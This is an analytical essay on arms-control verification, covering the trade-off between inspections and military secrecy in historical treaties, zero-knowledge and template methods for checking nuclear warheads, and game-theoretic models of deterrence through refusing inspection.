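Similar fermenters, which are tanks for growing microbes, can be used to make vaccines or biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans such weapons but has no inspectorate to check compliance. The discovery of a huge Soviet weapons programme gave governments an obvious reason to add inspections. But in 1991 the United States opposed stronger monitoring, mainly to protect its own biodefence programme, according to a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas that Coe and Vaynman cite. Although the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, it preferred to remain uncertain about Russia rather than open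 its own laboratories to inspectors.

Whether a complying state lets inspectors in also depends on the terms of the agreement and the kind of state. A limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because one hidden bomb makes less difference to a state that already has 100. A government whose army runs its nuclear plants and also protects it from a coup has far more to lose from inspections than a country with a free press and privately owned plants, which has already made public much of what an inspector might learn.

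A neutral inspectorate could in principle solve the problem by telling A only whether B was complying. But B would have to trust that there were no spies on the inspection teams, and the CIA reportedly placed spies on the teams in Iraq.

### Warships, but not armies or aircraft

Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 restricted the size, guns and total tonnage of large warships without providing for inspections. Shipyards took years to build a battleship and usually did so in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty thought investigation was unnecessary because there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". A navy might have hidden a little extra tonnage, but the Admiralty expected to notice a large excess.

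Aircraft and soldiers were harder to count. A factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers. Governments knew inspections could deal with this. The Allies had supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and even the French, who tended to be strict, accepted that it had worked. France wanted inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain refused.

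Coe and Vaynman found in British cabinet papers that Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would reveal its military weakness. Stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty wrote that this was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had also promised in the Locarno treaty to help defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that inspections would show France that the promise was worthless. American officials also worried that inspectors would tell Japan too much about the defences of the Philippines.

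These papers are good evidence because ministers gave their reasons in private, where they had less need to look reasonable. Britain's case does not quite fit the model, in which B fears that inspections will help its rival in a conflict, because Britain was partly afraid of losing an ally's trust. The naval treaties also show that easy monitoring does not guarantee that an agreement will last. Japan and Germany abandoned the limits in the 1930s, after political changes at home.

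### Missile silos and SALT I

American officials recognised the trade-off early in the Cold War. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA compared how much each side would learn beyond the agreed subject of inspections, and recommended limiting them to protect American secrets, even though only unrestricted inspections could ensure full Soviet disclosure. In 1959 the Soviet Union also warned, in a disarmament proposal at the United Nations, that inspectors might gather information that harmed national security.

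In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of bombers, missiles and missile defences. It asked for extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected. American officials also had doubts, because inspectors checking the parts of a missile that carry its warheads might learn how those warheads worked. They concluded that factory inspections would not be in the American interest, but that they could not verify Soviet compliance without them.

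Eight years later the two governments signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers and provided for no inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites. Satellites could reliably photograph silos but not the missiles inside, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines rather than the missiles that the freeze proposal had focused on. This is strong evidence that monitoring influenced what the agreement limited. In the worked example, the improvement in monitoring would correspond to an increase in A's unilateral detection from 0.2 to more than 0.49, which allows a deal without inspectors.

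Besides satellites, the missiles themselves had changed and were easier to distinguish from space rockets. An American intelligence estimate of 1962 reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same rockets and launch sites, which made them hard to tell apart. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was putting its long-range missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets still flew from well-known launch sites. The Soviet Union had also roughly caught up in numbers by the early 1970s. In 1964 it was behind, and a freeze would have made its inferiority permanent, so it might have rejected one even if nobody had asked for inspections.

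### The INF Treaty and New START

Unlike missiles in silos, those covered by the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) travelled on trucks and could change position at night. Satellites could not track them reliably, so a ban would need inspections. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, and American officials also began to worry about them as a deal came closer. Soviet inspectors might have learned about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Officials nicknamed the inspection plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA suggested dropping on-site inspections altogether.

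In the second round, which began in 1985, the United States narrowed its demands. It proposed to monitor a single missile factory in the Soviet Union, where workers made a permitted missile that closely resembled a banned one, and it developed a scanner that could tell the two apart inside their closed canisters. Some ways to cheat would remain, but American officials judged that they could detect enough of the cheating. The 1987 treaty eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It allowed short-notice inspections, as well as continuous monitoring at the gates of one factory in each country.

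Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what they had to lose. At an August 1986 Politburo meeting on inspections of conventional forces, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders outvoted him. They had come to believe that the generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment. By April 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was offering more intrusive inspections than the United States would accept, and in the last weeks of the talks the Americans were trying to exclude some of their own sites.

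Coe and Vaynman treat this as a change from a severe trade-off to a mild one. The American evidence supports them, because the officials designed inspections that would reveal less. The Soviet evidence is more ambiguous. Soviet factories and divisions held much the same secrets in 1986 as in 1983, but new leaders judged those secrets differently and wanted more control over their own armed forces. If politics can change a government's view of the trade-off so quickly, the trade-off and domestic politics are hard to treat as separate explanations.

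New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. A satellite can show a silo but not how many warheads the missile inside carries, so inspectors visited bases, chose individual missiles and counted the warheads on them. The host could cover the warheads to hide their shape. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

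Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin complained when he announced the decision that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian strategic bomber bases and now wanted to inspect such bases. The treaty expired in February 2026.

Putin objected to showing military sites to a country that might help someone attack them, which closely resembles Coe and Vaynman's argument. But Russia had accepted these inspections for about a decade, and the inspectors' methods had not changed. The war had made the same information more dangerous, or had given Russia a reason to pressure the United States, and we can't tell from a public speech which mattered more.

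### Domestic politics and the pursuit of advantage

Gallagher and several other scholars regard domestic politics as the greatest obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic disputes are so hard to resolve because inspections are risky. Hawks and doves in Washington disagreed about how likely the Soviet Union was to cheat and how much harm it could do. If inspections had revealed only whether each side was cheating, both governments could have accepted as many as the most suspicious senator wanted, and the dispute would have ended.

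That reply works against politicians who object to uncertainty, but not against those who object to the agreement itself. In *No Losers*, an essay on the state of nuclear arms control, Perkovich estimates that almost all Republican senators would reject any treaty that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran would accept. He argues that American politicians now risk punishment at home for any compromise with an adversary. More inspections would not remove that risk.

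Perkovich also describes how American presidents win military and congressional support for treaties by promising money for other weapons. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that the government was using the SALT talks to push Congress into heavy additional arms spending. In the model, these payments reduce S, the amount the two sides save by having a deal. A smaller S leaves less money to reward compliance, so even harmless inspections might not be enough.

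Other historians emphasise the pursuit of advantage. John Maurer finds that the United States preferred to limit the kinds of weapon in which the Soviet Union was ahead, and James Cameron argues that American beliefs about nuclear superiority affected how willing the country was to negotiate. Coe and Vaynman answer that a government that wants superiority should still want to avoid the expense of an arms race, and could offer an unequal agreement that gave it the same advantage.

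This answer depends on the model's assumption that both sides know how a conflict would turn out. Suppose A in the worked example believed it would get 7.5 from an arms race, while B still expected 3. Together they would demand 10.5 but have only 10 to share, so they could not agree even if inspections were perfect and exposed no secrets. A government that overestimates its chances in a race could therefore prevent a deal for reasons unrelated to inspection.

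Governments also make proposals they expect the other side to refuse. Perkovich recounts that Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, persuaded President Reagan in 1981 to propose eliminating all INF missiles, partly because appearing to pursue arms control would help persuade Congress to fund new weapons. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that the United States sometimes asked for inspections it would not have accepted at home, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse. A negotiation that broke down over inspections may therefore have failed for another reason.

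The pursuit of advantage also explains some cases that Coe and Vaynman's theory does not address. The theory is better at explaining why states do not sign agreements than why they leave them. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences. Perkovich notes that Russia was complying with that treaty at the time, and that Iran was complying with its nuclear deal when President Trump abandoned it. An inability to check compliance did not cause either withdrawal.

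Several of these explanations can apply at once. Chinese leaders believe that openness about their nuclear forces would help the United States to target them, which is the transparency–security trade-off. They also doubt that the United States would accept an equal balance, or that a new president would keep a predecessor's promises, so solving any one of these problems would leave the other two.

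Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the cases important, but to work out how much of this spending could have been avoided with safer inspections, one would also need to know how many of the negotiations would then have succeeded.

### Better sensors and better spying

Satellites helped make SALT I possible, but Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that whether better sensors make arms control easier depends on where the sensors are and whether the inspected state can control what they record.

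Sensors outside the inspected country usually help. A rival can photograph a base from orbit whether or not it has signed a treaty, so using the same photographs to check compliance creates no new danger. Small satellites have made such pictures cheaper and more frequent. By April 2021, nearly 1,000 satellites weighing about 10 kilograms or less were operating, and companies and universities owned around 80% of them. A government can also publish commercial pictures as evidence of a violation without revealing what its own secret satellites can photograph.

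A state that knows what satellites can see may also learn how to hide from them. In 1979 American officials worried that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of US reconnaissance satellites, and members of Congress questioned whether the United States could still monitor compliance with SALT II, the treaty that followed SALT I. But better concealment can also make inspections easier to accept, because a state that can reliably hide its other secrets can let inspectors come closer without exposing them.

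Sensors inside the inspected country are more of a problem. A host can decide where a human inspector goes and for how long, but not where the inspector looks or what the inspector remembers. It has more control over a camera, because it can fix the camera's position and resolution. Drones are harder to accept for close inspections, because they can collect many kinds of data and their owners often keep the technology secret. To prove that an advanced sensor records only what the treaty allows, the inspecting side might have to explain how it works, and so reveal its own secrets. An older instrument that both sides understand may therefore be more acceptable than a better one. In the worked example, B would have to treat an unfamiliar sensor as if it moved 3 units of conflict value, even if it moved only 0.5.

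Software that analyses the data raises the same difficulty. AI can search many images and records for signs of a violation, but the inspected state may not know what else a secret algorithm could infer from data that looked harmless when it agreed to share them. Vaynman therefore expects AI monitoring tools to make agreements less likely overall. This is a forecast, because satellites were the only technology she examined that had an established role in checking treaties when she wrote.

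## Checking a weapon without learning its design

New START inspectors counted covered warheads, so they could not confirm that each object was a real nuclear weapon. This hardly mattered, because neither country gained anything by counting a dummy towards its own limit. But under a treaty that required governments to dismantle warheads, a government could gain by taking apart a convincing dummy in front of the inspectors and keeping the real weapon in storage. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm that each object was real before it was dismantled.

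A warhead's owner has good reasons not to let inspectors look inside it. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, warn that design details could help another country build or improve its own weapons, and help an adversary predict how the owner's weapons would perform. Many people also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits disclosing such details, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026). No state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of another state's warheads under an arms control agreement.

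### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a milder version of the problem. During a challenge inspection, the host can negotiate what the inspectors see, an arrangement the convention calls managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals relevant to the convention, or ask the inspectors to enter only some buildings, which they pick at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it kept closed is unrelated to the suspected violation.

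Suppose a government suspects that a pesticide factory in another country is making nerve agent. The owner could protect the factory's commercial secrets by covering the displays that show process temperatures, and inspectors could still find out whether the suspicion is right by testing the pipes for nerve agent.

Australia wrote managed access into national law three years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect (Australian Government, 1994), but no government has ever requested a challenge inspection. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but did not request an inspection. In April 2018, a Syrian government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people. Two years later, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden,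 2020) still described such a request as "uncharted territory".

According to the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), the convention's inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, has handled other compliance problems by gentler means, such as informal clarification and technical assistance. Nobody knows whether an accusing country would believe a host country that had covered half of its factory.

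Managed access works best when the host can separate its secrets from the evidence inspectors need. In a warhead, the two are largely the same, because the amount, type and arrangement of the nuclear material would both prove that the object is a weapon and reveal how to build it.

### Attributes and templates

Weapons laboratories have developed two ways to test a warhead. One, the attribute method, checks an object for properties a warhead should have. In *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, Yan and Glaser describe a system that Russian scientists built with American support. It tested whether an object contained plutonium, whether there was more than 2 kg of it, and whether its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapon-grade material. The scientists demonstrated the system in Sarov, Russia, in 2009 on several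 kilograms of plutonium, but not on a warhead.

An attribute test is easy to try on unclassified material, but a host can plan around it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the two sides have agreed on thresholds, the host knows exactly which ways of cheating will go undetected. If a warhead contained 4 kg of plutonium, its owner could keep back almost 2 kg and still pass the Russian test. The remaining plutonium could also be a rough slab instead of a precisely shaped weapon part.

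The template method compares the object with a reference warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine. An instrument records a fingerprint of each, usually from the gamma rays they give off, and checks whether the two match. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes an American system that uses only 16 numbers per object. It grew out of one that the Pantex nuclear weapons plant in Texas has used since 1994 to identify plutonium cores in their containers.

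Yan and Glaser write that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes, because the host has to match a whole fingerprint. But each type of warhead needs its own reference, and the fingerprint is secret, so someone has to protect it between inspections.

### A device that both sides have to trust

Both methods collect data that the inspector must not see. Designers therefore use an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only a yes or no, for instance with a green or red light.

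If the inspector supplied the device, the host would worry that a hidden component might store the measurements for later. If the host supplied it, the inspector would worry that the green light might come on whatever was in the container. Designing it together would help, but the device would probably stay with the host between inspections, and the host could alter it. After the device had measured a warhead, the host would be reluctant to let the inspector take the device apart, because its memory might contain secret design information.

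Modern electronics make an information barrier harder to trust. A chip can have millions of components about 50 nanometres across, which are too small to check with X-ray imaging. A device that monitored AI workloads would have the same problem. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2020) calls it "extremely difficult" to satisfy both sides that an information barrier is trustworthy. One American team bought ordinary commercial parts without telling the sellers what they were for, and chose among them at random. Other researchers proposed using computers from the 1980s, which have larger components. Both ideas make tampering harder, but each side would still have to trust the software.

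### The zero-knowledge method

In 2014 Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston, of Princeton University, and the computer scientist Boaz Barak published a method in *Nature* that avoids recording the secret. It adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Glaser and colleagues had explained the idea two years earlier with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and, for each pair, puts the same random number of marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair hold the same number. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals are equal, he can be fairly confident that the bags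 held the same number, because Alice could have fooled him only by rigging the one pair he did not check. He still cannot work out how many marbles were in each bag, because he does not know how many were already in the buckets.

With warheads, the marbles are bubbles. The detector is a tube of gel full of tiny superheated droplets, and a neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. Anyone can count the bubbles afterwards, and the detector itself contains no electronics. A neutron beam shines through the warhead onto an array of these tubes, so each tube's count depends on what is in front of it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out a procedure that works roughly like this:

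1. The inspector chooses a reference warhead, for example from a deployed missile. It goes into a sealed container, as does the item for dismantlement.
2. The two sides agree on a total for each detector, which is the number of bubbles it would show if nothing stood in the beam.
3. The inspector announces how to turn the containers and which detector positions to use.
4. The host works out in private how many bubbles a genuine warhead would add at each position. It then preloads two detectors per position with the rest of the agreed total, and covers them so that the inspector cannot count the bubbles.
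5. The inspector decides which detector of each pair to use on the reference warhead and which to use on the item.
6. The host exposes both objects to the same number of neutrons, and the two sides count the bubbles.

*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) uses an agreed total of 5,000 bubbles in its simulations. A genuine warhead would add about 3,200 bubbles at one position, so the host secretly preloads about 1,800 there. After the measurement, the detector shows about 5,000, which the inspector already expected, so the result reveals nothing about the 3,200.

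The random variation must not reveal anything either. Counts of this kind typically vary by the square root of their average, which is about 71 for a total of 5,000. If every preload were exactly 1,800, only the other 3,200 would vary, by about 57. An inspector who saw enough results could measure that smaller variation and calculate the 3,200 from it. The host therefore lets the preload vary randomly too, by about 42. The combined variation is then √(42² + 57²), or about 71, which is the same for any split of the 5,000.

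Suppose the host substitutes a fake that lets more neutrons through and so adds 3,500 bubbles. A host that knows this number could preload a detector with 1,500 bubbles instead of 1,800, but it does not know which detector the inspector will use on which object.

| Preload | Object in the beam | Bubbles added | Total | Distance from 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | Genuine warhead | 3,200 | 5,000 | None |
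| 1,800 | Fake | 3,500 | 5,300 | 4.2 standard deviations above |
| 1,500 | Fake | 3,500 | 5,000 | None |
| 1,500 | Genuine warhead | 3,200 | 4,700 | 4.2 standard deviations below |

If the host prepares one detector of each kind, the inspector has a 50% chance of matching each one with the wrong item and exposing the fake. The host would get through five independent rounds undetected only about 3% of the time. Preloading both detectors with 1,500 would be worse for the host, because the reference warhead would then give the wrong total every time.

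A better fake might add 3,250 bubbles, only 50 too many, which an inspector could not distinguish from chance with a single detector. But if 50 detectors showed an average surplus of 50, the inspector could be almost certain that something was wrong, because chance would typically move that average by only about 10. Glaser and colleagues simulated fakes in which lead replaced the tungsten rings in a test object. With 60 to 65 detectors, each with an agreed total of 1,000, their best test missed fewer than 1% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine items, which the inspectors would then retest.

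### How a failed measurement could leak

The warhead's design stays secret only if the detectors show the expected total of 5,000 bubbles. If the neutron source failed to switch on, a detector would show only its preload of 1,800, and the inspector could subtract that from 5,000 to get 3,200, the count that was meant to stay secret. If the warhead were slightly misplaced, the detectors would show too many bubbles on one side of each internal edge and too few on the other, which would reveal the outlines of its parts.

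Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) raised these problems in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, after a panel at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the method. The panel also expected inspectors to want proof that the equipment could reject a fake, but a rejection would reveal part of the preload. Cryptographers can repeat a digital test thousands of times to rule out errors, whereas each warhead measurement might take hours. The panel concluded that the resemblance to cryptography "breaks down quickly". It did like letting the inspector choose detectors at the last minute, which could also improve other methods.

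Mixing up the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles partly solves this, because the inspector sees the totals but not where each came from. The host might also want to check the detectors in private, but the inspector would then suspect tampering. Glaser and Goldston suggest photographing the detectors before this check and leaving the film undeveloped. If the host finds nothing sensitive and releases the detectors, the inspector can develop the film and check that the bubbles have not changed. If the host refuses to release them, it protects its secret, but the inspector gets no result.

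### Laboratory tests

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a small version of the system at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and described it in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They represented the warhead with five-centimetre cubes of steel and aluminium under an aluminium hood, and placed seven detectors behind it. They repeated each test ten times and added up the bubbles in each detector, for an agreed total of about 1,200 per detector.

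The genuine arrangement passed, with deviations no larger than chance would often produce. The researchers then tested four fakes and clearly detected three: one with the cubes swapped from left to right, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, was harder to detect. A genuine item would deviate by at least as much in about 1.3% of tests, so an inspector who rejected only results with a probability below 1% would have accepted the fake.

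This was good evidence that preloading works with simple objects, but it did not test nuclear material. The beam also used only very fast neutrons. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) describes this as a weakness. Such neutrons interact similarly with different isotopes of an element, so a host might replace bomb material with a cheaper isotope. Researchers have proposed adding measurements at other neutron energies.

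Vavrek and his colleagues at MIT tried another approach that uses a beam of high-energy photons. Each isotope absorbs photons at its own energies, so the more of it a warhead contains, the fewer of those photons get through. The photons that do get through strike a foil that contains the same isotopes in amounts known only to the host. The foil re-emits some of them, and the inspector measures these. A weak signal could mean a lot of uranium in the warhead or little in the foil, so the inspector can't calculate either amount. But if the foil stays the same, a genuine warhead should give the same signal as the reference warhead.

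The MIT team used plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic to stand in for a warhead. It made fakes by replacing all or half of the uranium with lead, and it could distinguish the fakes with no uranium from the genuine objects with high confidence. The method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the disguised signal as well as the verdict. The researchers acknowledge some uncertainty about how well it protects the secret.

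More recent work has made the equipment smaller and simpler. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed that a beam of slower neutrons could also detect differences in isotopes and shape. *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System* (Zalavadia, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes a portable version in which the neutrons travel only two metres.

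Kowitt and colleagues used a similar system to build an information barrier without any digital electronics. It has about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, large enough to X-ray or test one by one. The full signal passes through only 15 of them. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, and uranium-235 absorbs many of those that would arrive about 56 microseconds after each pulse. The circuit counts the neutrons that arrive between 54 and 58 microseconds after the pulse. It also counts those that arrive between 95 and 105 microseconds, when neither main uranium isotope absorbs strongly. The first count divided by the second falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises.

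The researchers used highly enriched uranium as the genuine item and depleted uranium as the fake. A sheet of uranium in front of each object disguised the result, as the foil did in the MIT experiment. The ratios were 0.372 and 0.482, a difference of six standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance.

But this was an easy test because it compared the two extremes of enrichment. The team had no plutonium to test, used flat plates, and did not try a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. On one day the neutron source's output varied by more than 15%, and the six-standard-deviation result comes only from the two days when the output was stable. The circuit is only one part of the equipment, and someone could still tamper with the detector or the cables.

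To guard against tampering, Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspector supply several copies of the equipment and let the host take apart all but two. For ten copies, their formula gives about a 2% chance that a malicious substitution goes undetected. This is the chance that the host keeps both rigged copies when exactly two are rigged, so it applies only if the inspector needs both to cheat. A single rigged copy would escape dismantling one time in five.

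### The first template and the missing warheads

Every template method assumes the reference warhead is real. If it is a fake, the inspectors will approve identical fakes. The Sandia panel observed that the items could match each other perfectly and still be equivalent to empty containers.

The usual proposal is to take the reference warhead from a deployed missile that the inspectors choose without warning. A government might have put fakes on some missiles in advance, but it could not know which missile the inspectors would choose, and each fake would leave it with one fewer usable warhead. Marleau and colleagues suggest choosing several warheads and checking that they match. If half of a large missile force carried fakes, three random choices would all be fakes only about one time in eight, and a mix of real and fake warheads would not match. This is a reasonable safeguard for common warheads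 on deployed missiles, but it would not help with a retired type that is no longer on any missile. The panel thought the reference warhead would have to be present at every later measurement, so the inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody swapped or altered it between measurements.

The methods also cannot detect a warhead that its owner never presents. A country with 1,200 warheads could declare 1,000, prove that all of them are genuine and keep the other 200. Glaser and Goldston list hidden warheads as a separate and very important problem that their work does not address. Undeclared nuclear sites pose the same problem, but a warhead is much easier to hide than an enrichment plant.

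Better records could help a little. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype for tracking declared warheads. Each government makes cryptographic commitments, which fix the contents of its records without revealing them, like sealed envelopes. It later proves that the records comply with the treaty. Governments have not used the prototype, and it could not detect a warhead left out from the start. But if inspectors later found one, its owner could not claim that it had always been on the list.

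## How refusing inspection can deter an attack

Some governments would rather not prove anything about their weapons, even with instruments that hide a warhead's design, because an enemy that is unsure what they have may not attack. This is usually called "deterrence by doubt", a name that Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, trace to an Iraqi general's description of Saddam Hussein's policy.

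Deterrence by doubt means discouraging an attack by leaving the attacker unsure whether a government is armed. It works only if the attacker is still unsure after the government refuses inspection, and there is a simple argument that the attacker would not be.

### What a refusal reveals

Suppose a treaty bans a weapon, and inspections are cheap, accurate and harmless. Every government that keeps the treaty would let inspectors in to prove it. Only a violator would refuse, so other governments could conclude that any government that refused was breaking the treaty. Economists call this process unraveling, because each government that offers proof makes those still refusing look more suspicious.

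In an arms race, a country that refuses to show its weapons looks weak rather than guilty. Suppose a country is equally likely to have any number of missiles from zero to ten, and its rival is readier to attack the fewer it expects. If the country refuses to show its missiles, the rival expects five on average, so a country with six or more would do better to show them. The countries that still refuse then have 2.5 on average, so those with three, four or five show theirs too. This continues until only countries with no missiles refuse, and their rivals know they have none.

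Sobel (1992), in *How (and When) to Communicate with Enemies*, argues that being able to prove military strength leaves both sides worse off. Two countries that cannot see each other's arsenals may both decide that an attack is too risky. Once they can prove their strength, a well-armed country does so to discourage an attack, and staying silent becomes dangerous for a weaker one. Each side then knows when it is ahead, and one of them almost always attacks.

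Real refusals are less informative, because a government with nothing illegal to hide may still want to protect other military secrets. Suppose 30% of governments in some group are armed. Armed governments refuse inspection 90% of the time and unarmed ones 30% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a government that refuses is armed:

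(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 56%

The refusal raises the estimate from 30% to 56%, which is far from proof. The size of the increase depends on how differently armed and unarmed governments respond to inspection requests. If unarmed governments refused only 5% of the time, a refusal would raise the estimate to about 89%. If both groups always refused, the estimate would stay at 30%.

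Refusing inspection could prevent an attack if it raises a rival's estimate of the chance that the government is armed to 56%. Suppose the rival would gain 4 by attacking an unarmed government and lose 6 by attacking an armed one. It would attack only if it thought the government was less than 40% likely to be armed. Its estimate was below 40% before the refusal, so the refusal prevents an attack it would otherwise have made. Refusing also protects some governments that have no weapons.

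Slantchev points out in *Feigning Weakness* that a strong government may also keep quiet about its strength, because surprise can help it if war comes. An attacker who takes silence for weakness could therefore be badly wrong.

The 30% in this example is an assumption, and it is hard to justify if doubt alone can deter an attack. If doubt is enough to keep a government safe, it has no reason to pay for the weapons. Its rivals can work this out, and once they conclude that no government that refuses inspection is armed, they are no longer deterred. Benson and Wen describe this as a puzzle that any theory of ambiguity has to solve.

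### Weapons that inspectors can check, and intentions that they cannot

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, offer a solution. In their model a big power, A, faces a small power, B, that may acquire advanced weapons such as nuclear ones. Events happen in this order:

1. A's leader and B's leader each learn their own preferences, which the other cannot observe.
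2. A can send B a message, which costs nothing and commits A to nothing.
3. B decides whether to pay for an attempt to arm.
4. B learns whether the attempt succeeded, but A does not.
5. B decides whether to let inspectors in, at a small cost to itself. They never make mistakes, and they publish what they find.
6. A decides whether to attack.

A's preferences are represented by one number, *a*, which is A's gain from attacking an unarmed B. It is negative if A's leader would rather not attack. B's leader is either "normal" or "crazy". The crazy leader values the weapons more, and A fears him more because he might, for example, share them with terrorists. Baliga and Sjöström do not mean that he is irrational.

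The table shows what each side gets, in an invented example.

| Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks an armed B | *a* − 6 | −10 + 9.5 = −0.5 |
| A attacks an unarmed B | *a* | −10 |
| A leaves an armed B alone | −1 if B is normal, −10 if crazy | 0 if normal, more if crazy |
| A leaves an unarmed B alone | 0 | 0 |

In a war, B's weapons therefore recover 9.5 of the 10 it would otherwise lose. An attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 2.185 and succeeds half the time. B's leader has a 10% chance of being crazy, and *a* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −5 and 5.

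Before A knows anything about B's leader, leaving an armed B alone costs A an average of 1.9 (10% of 10 plus 90% of 1), while attacking it costs 6 in damage. Weapons therefore make an attack less attractive by 4.1. This divides A's possible leaders into three types:

- Doves (50%), with *a* below 0, do not want to attack an unarmed B.
- Opportunists (41%), with *a* between 0 and 4.1, would attack an unarmed B but not an armed one.
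- Hawks (9%), with *a* above 4.1, would attack either.

Inspectors can establish whether B has weapons, but not whether its leader is crazy. If B shows its weapons, A might conclude that B's leader is crazy and attack. This possibility stops the unraveling only if A would rather fight than leave a crazy leader armed. That is true here because A's loss from leaving him armed (10) is greater than its loss from war (6). If war were worse for A, showing weapons would always make an attack less likely, and full disclosure would be the only possible result.

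### Full disclosure

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither side could do better by being the only one to change. In a full disclosure equilibrium, A always finds out whether B is armed. For example, B might let inspectors in only when it has weapons to show, so a refusal would reveal that it was unarmed.

Every opportunist and hawk then attacks an unarmed B, which gives B a 50% risk of attack and an expected loss of 5. Only hawks attack an armed B, so the risk falls to 9% and the expected loss to 0.045. Arming successfully therefore saves B about 4.96. An attempt works half the time, so it is worth about 2.48 on average. This is more than its cost of 2.185, so B always tries. Because both types of leader try to arm, A learns nothing about B's leader from its weapons and still thinks he is probably normal.

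B ends up armed half the time. The overall chance of an attack is 0.5 × 9% + 0.5 × 50%, or 29.5%.

### Full ambiguity

With the same numbers, the two sides could also settle into full ambiguity, in which B never lets inspectors in. An unarmed B refuses because every opportunist would attack if it had proof that B was weak. B also refuses when it is armed, because A does not expect to see weapons and might take them as a sign of a crazy leader. If A did, it would attack unless *a* was below −4, so the risk of attack would be 90%, and even most doves would attack.

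Baliga and Sjöström justify this seemingly paranoid conclusion by arguing that a crazy leader gains more than a normal one from having weapons and being left in peace. He would therefore be more tempted to risk showing them. If A sees a leader take that risk, it is reasonable for A to suspect first that he is crazy.

A crazy B always tries to arm. A normal B arms only if it thinks an attack is likely enough. If the chance of attack is *p*, an attempt saves it *p* × 0.5 × 9.5 on average, which is more than the cost of 2.185 only when *p* is above 0.46. Baliga and Sjöström call this threshold the normalized cost of investing:

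normalized cost = cost of the attempt / (chance of success × value of the weapons in a war)

If the chance of attack were above 46%, every normal B would try to arm. Half of the opportunists would then be too cautious to attack, and the chance of attack would fall to 29.5%. If the chance of attack were below 46%, no normal B would arm, and A would attack more. The two sides therefore settle at 46%, which means A attacks when *a* is above 0.4.

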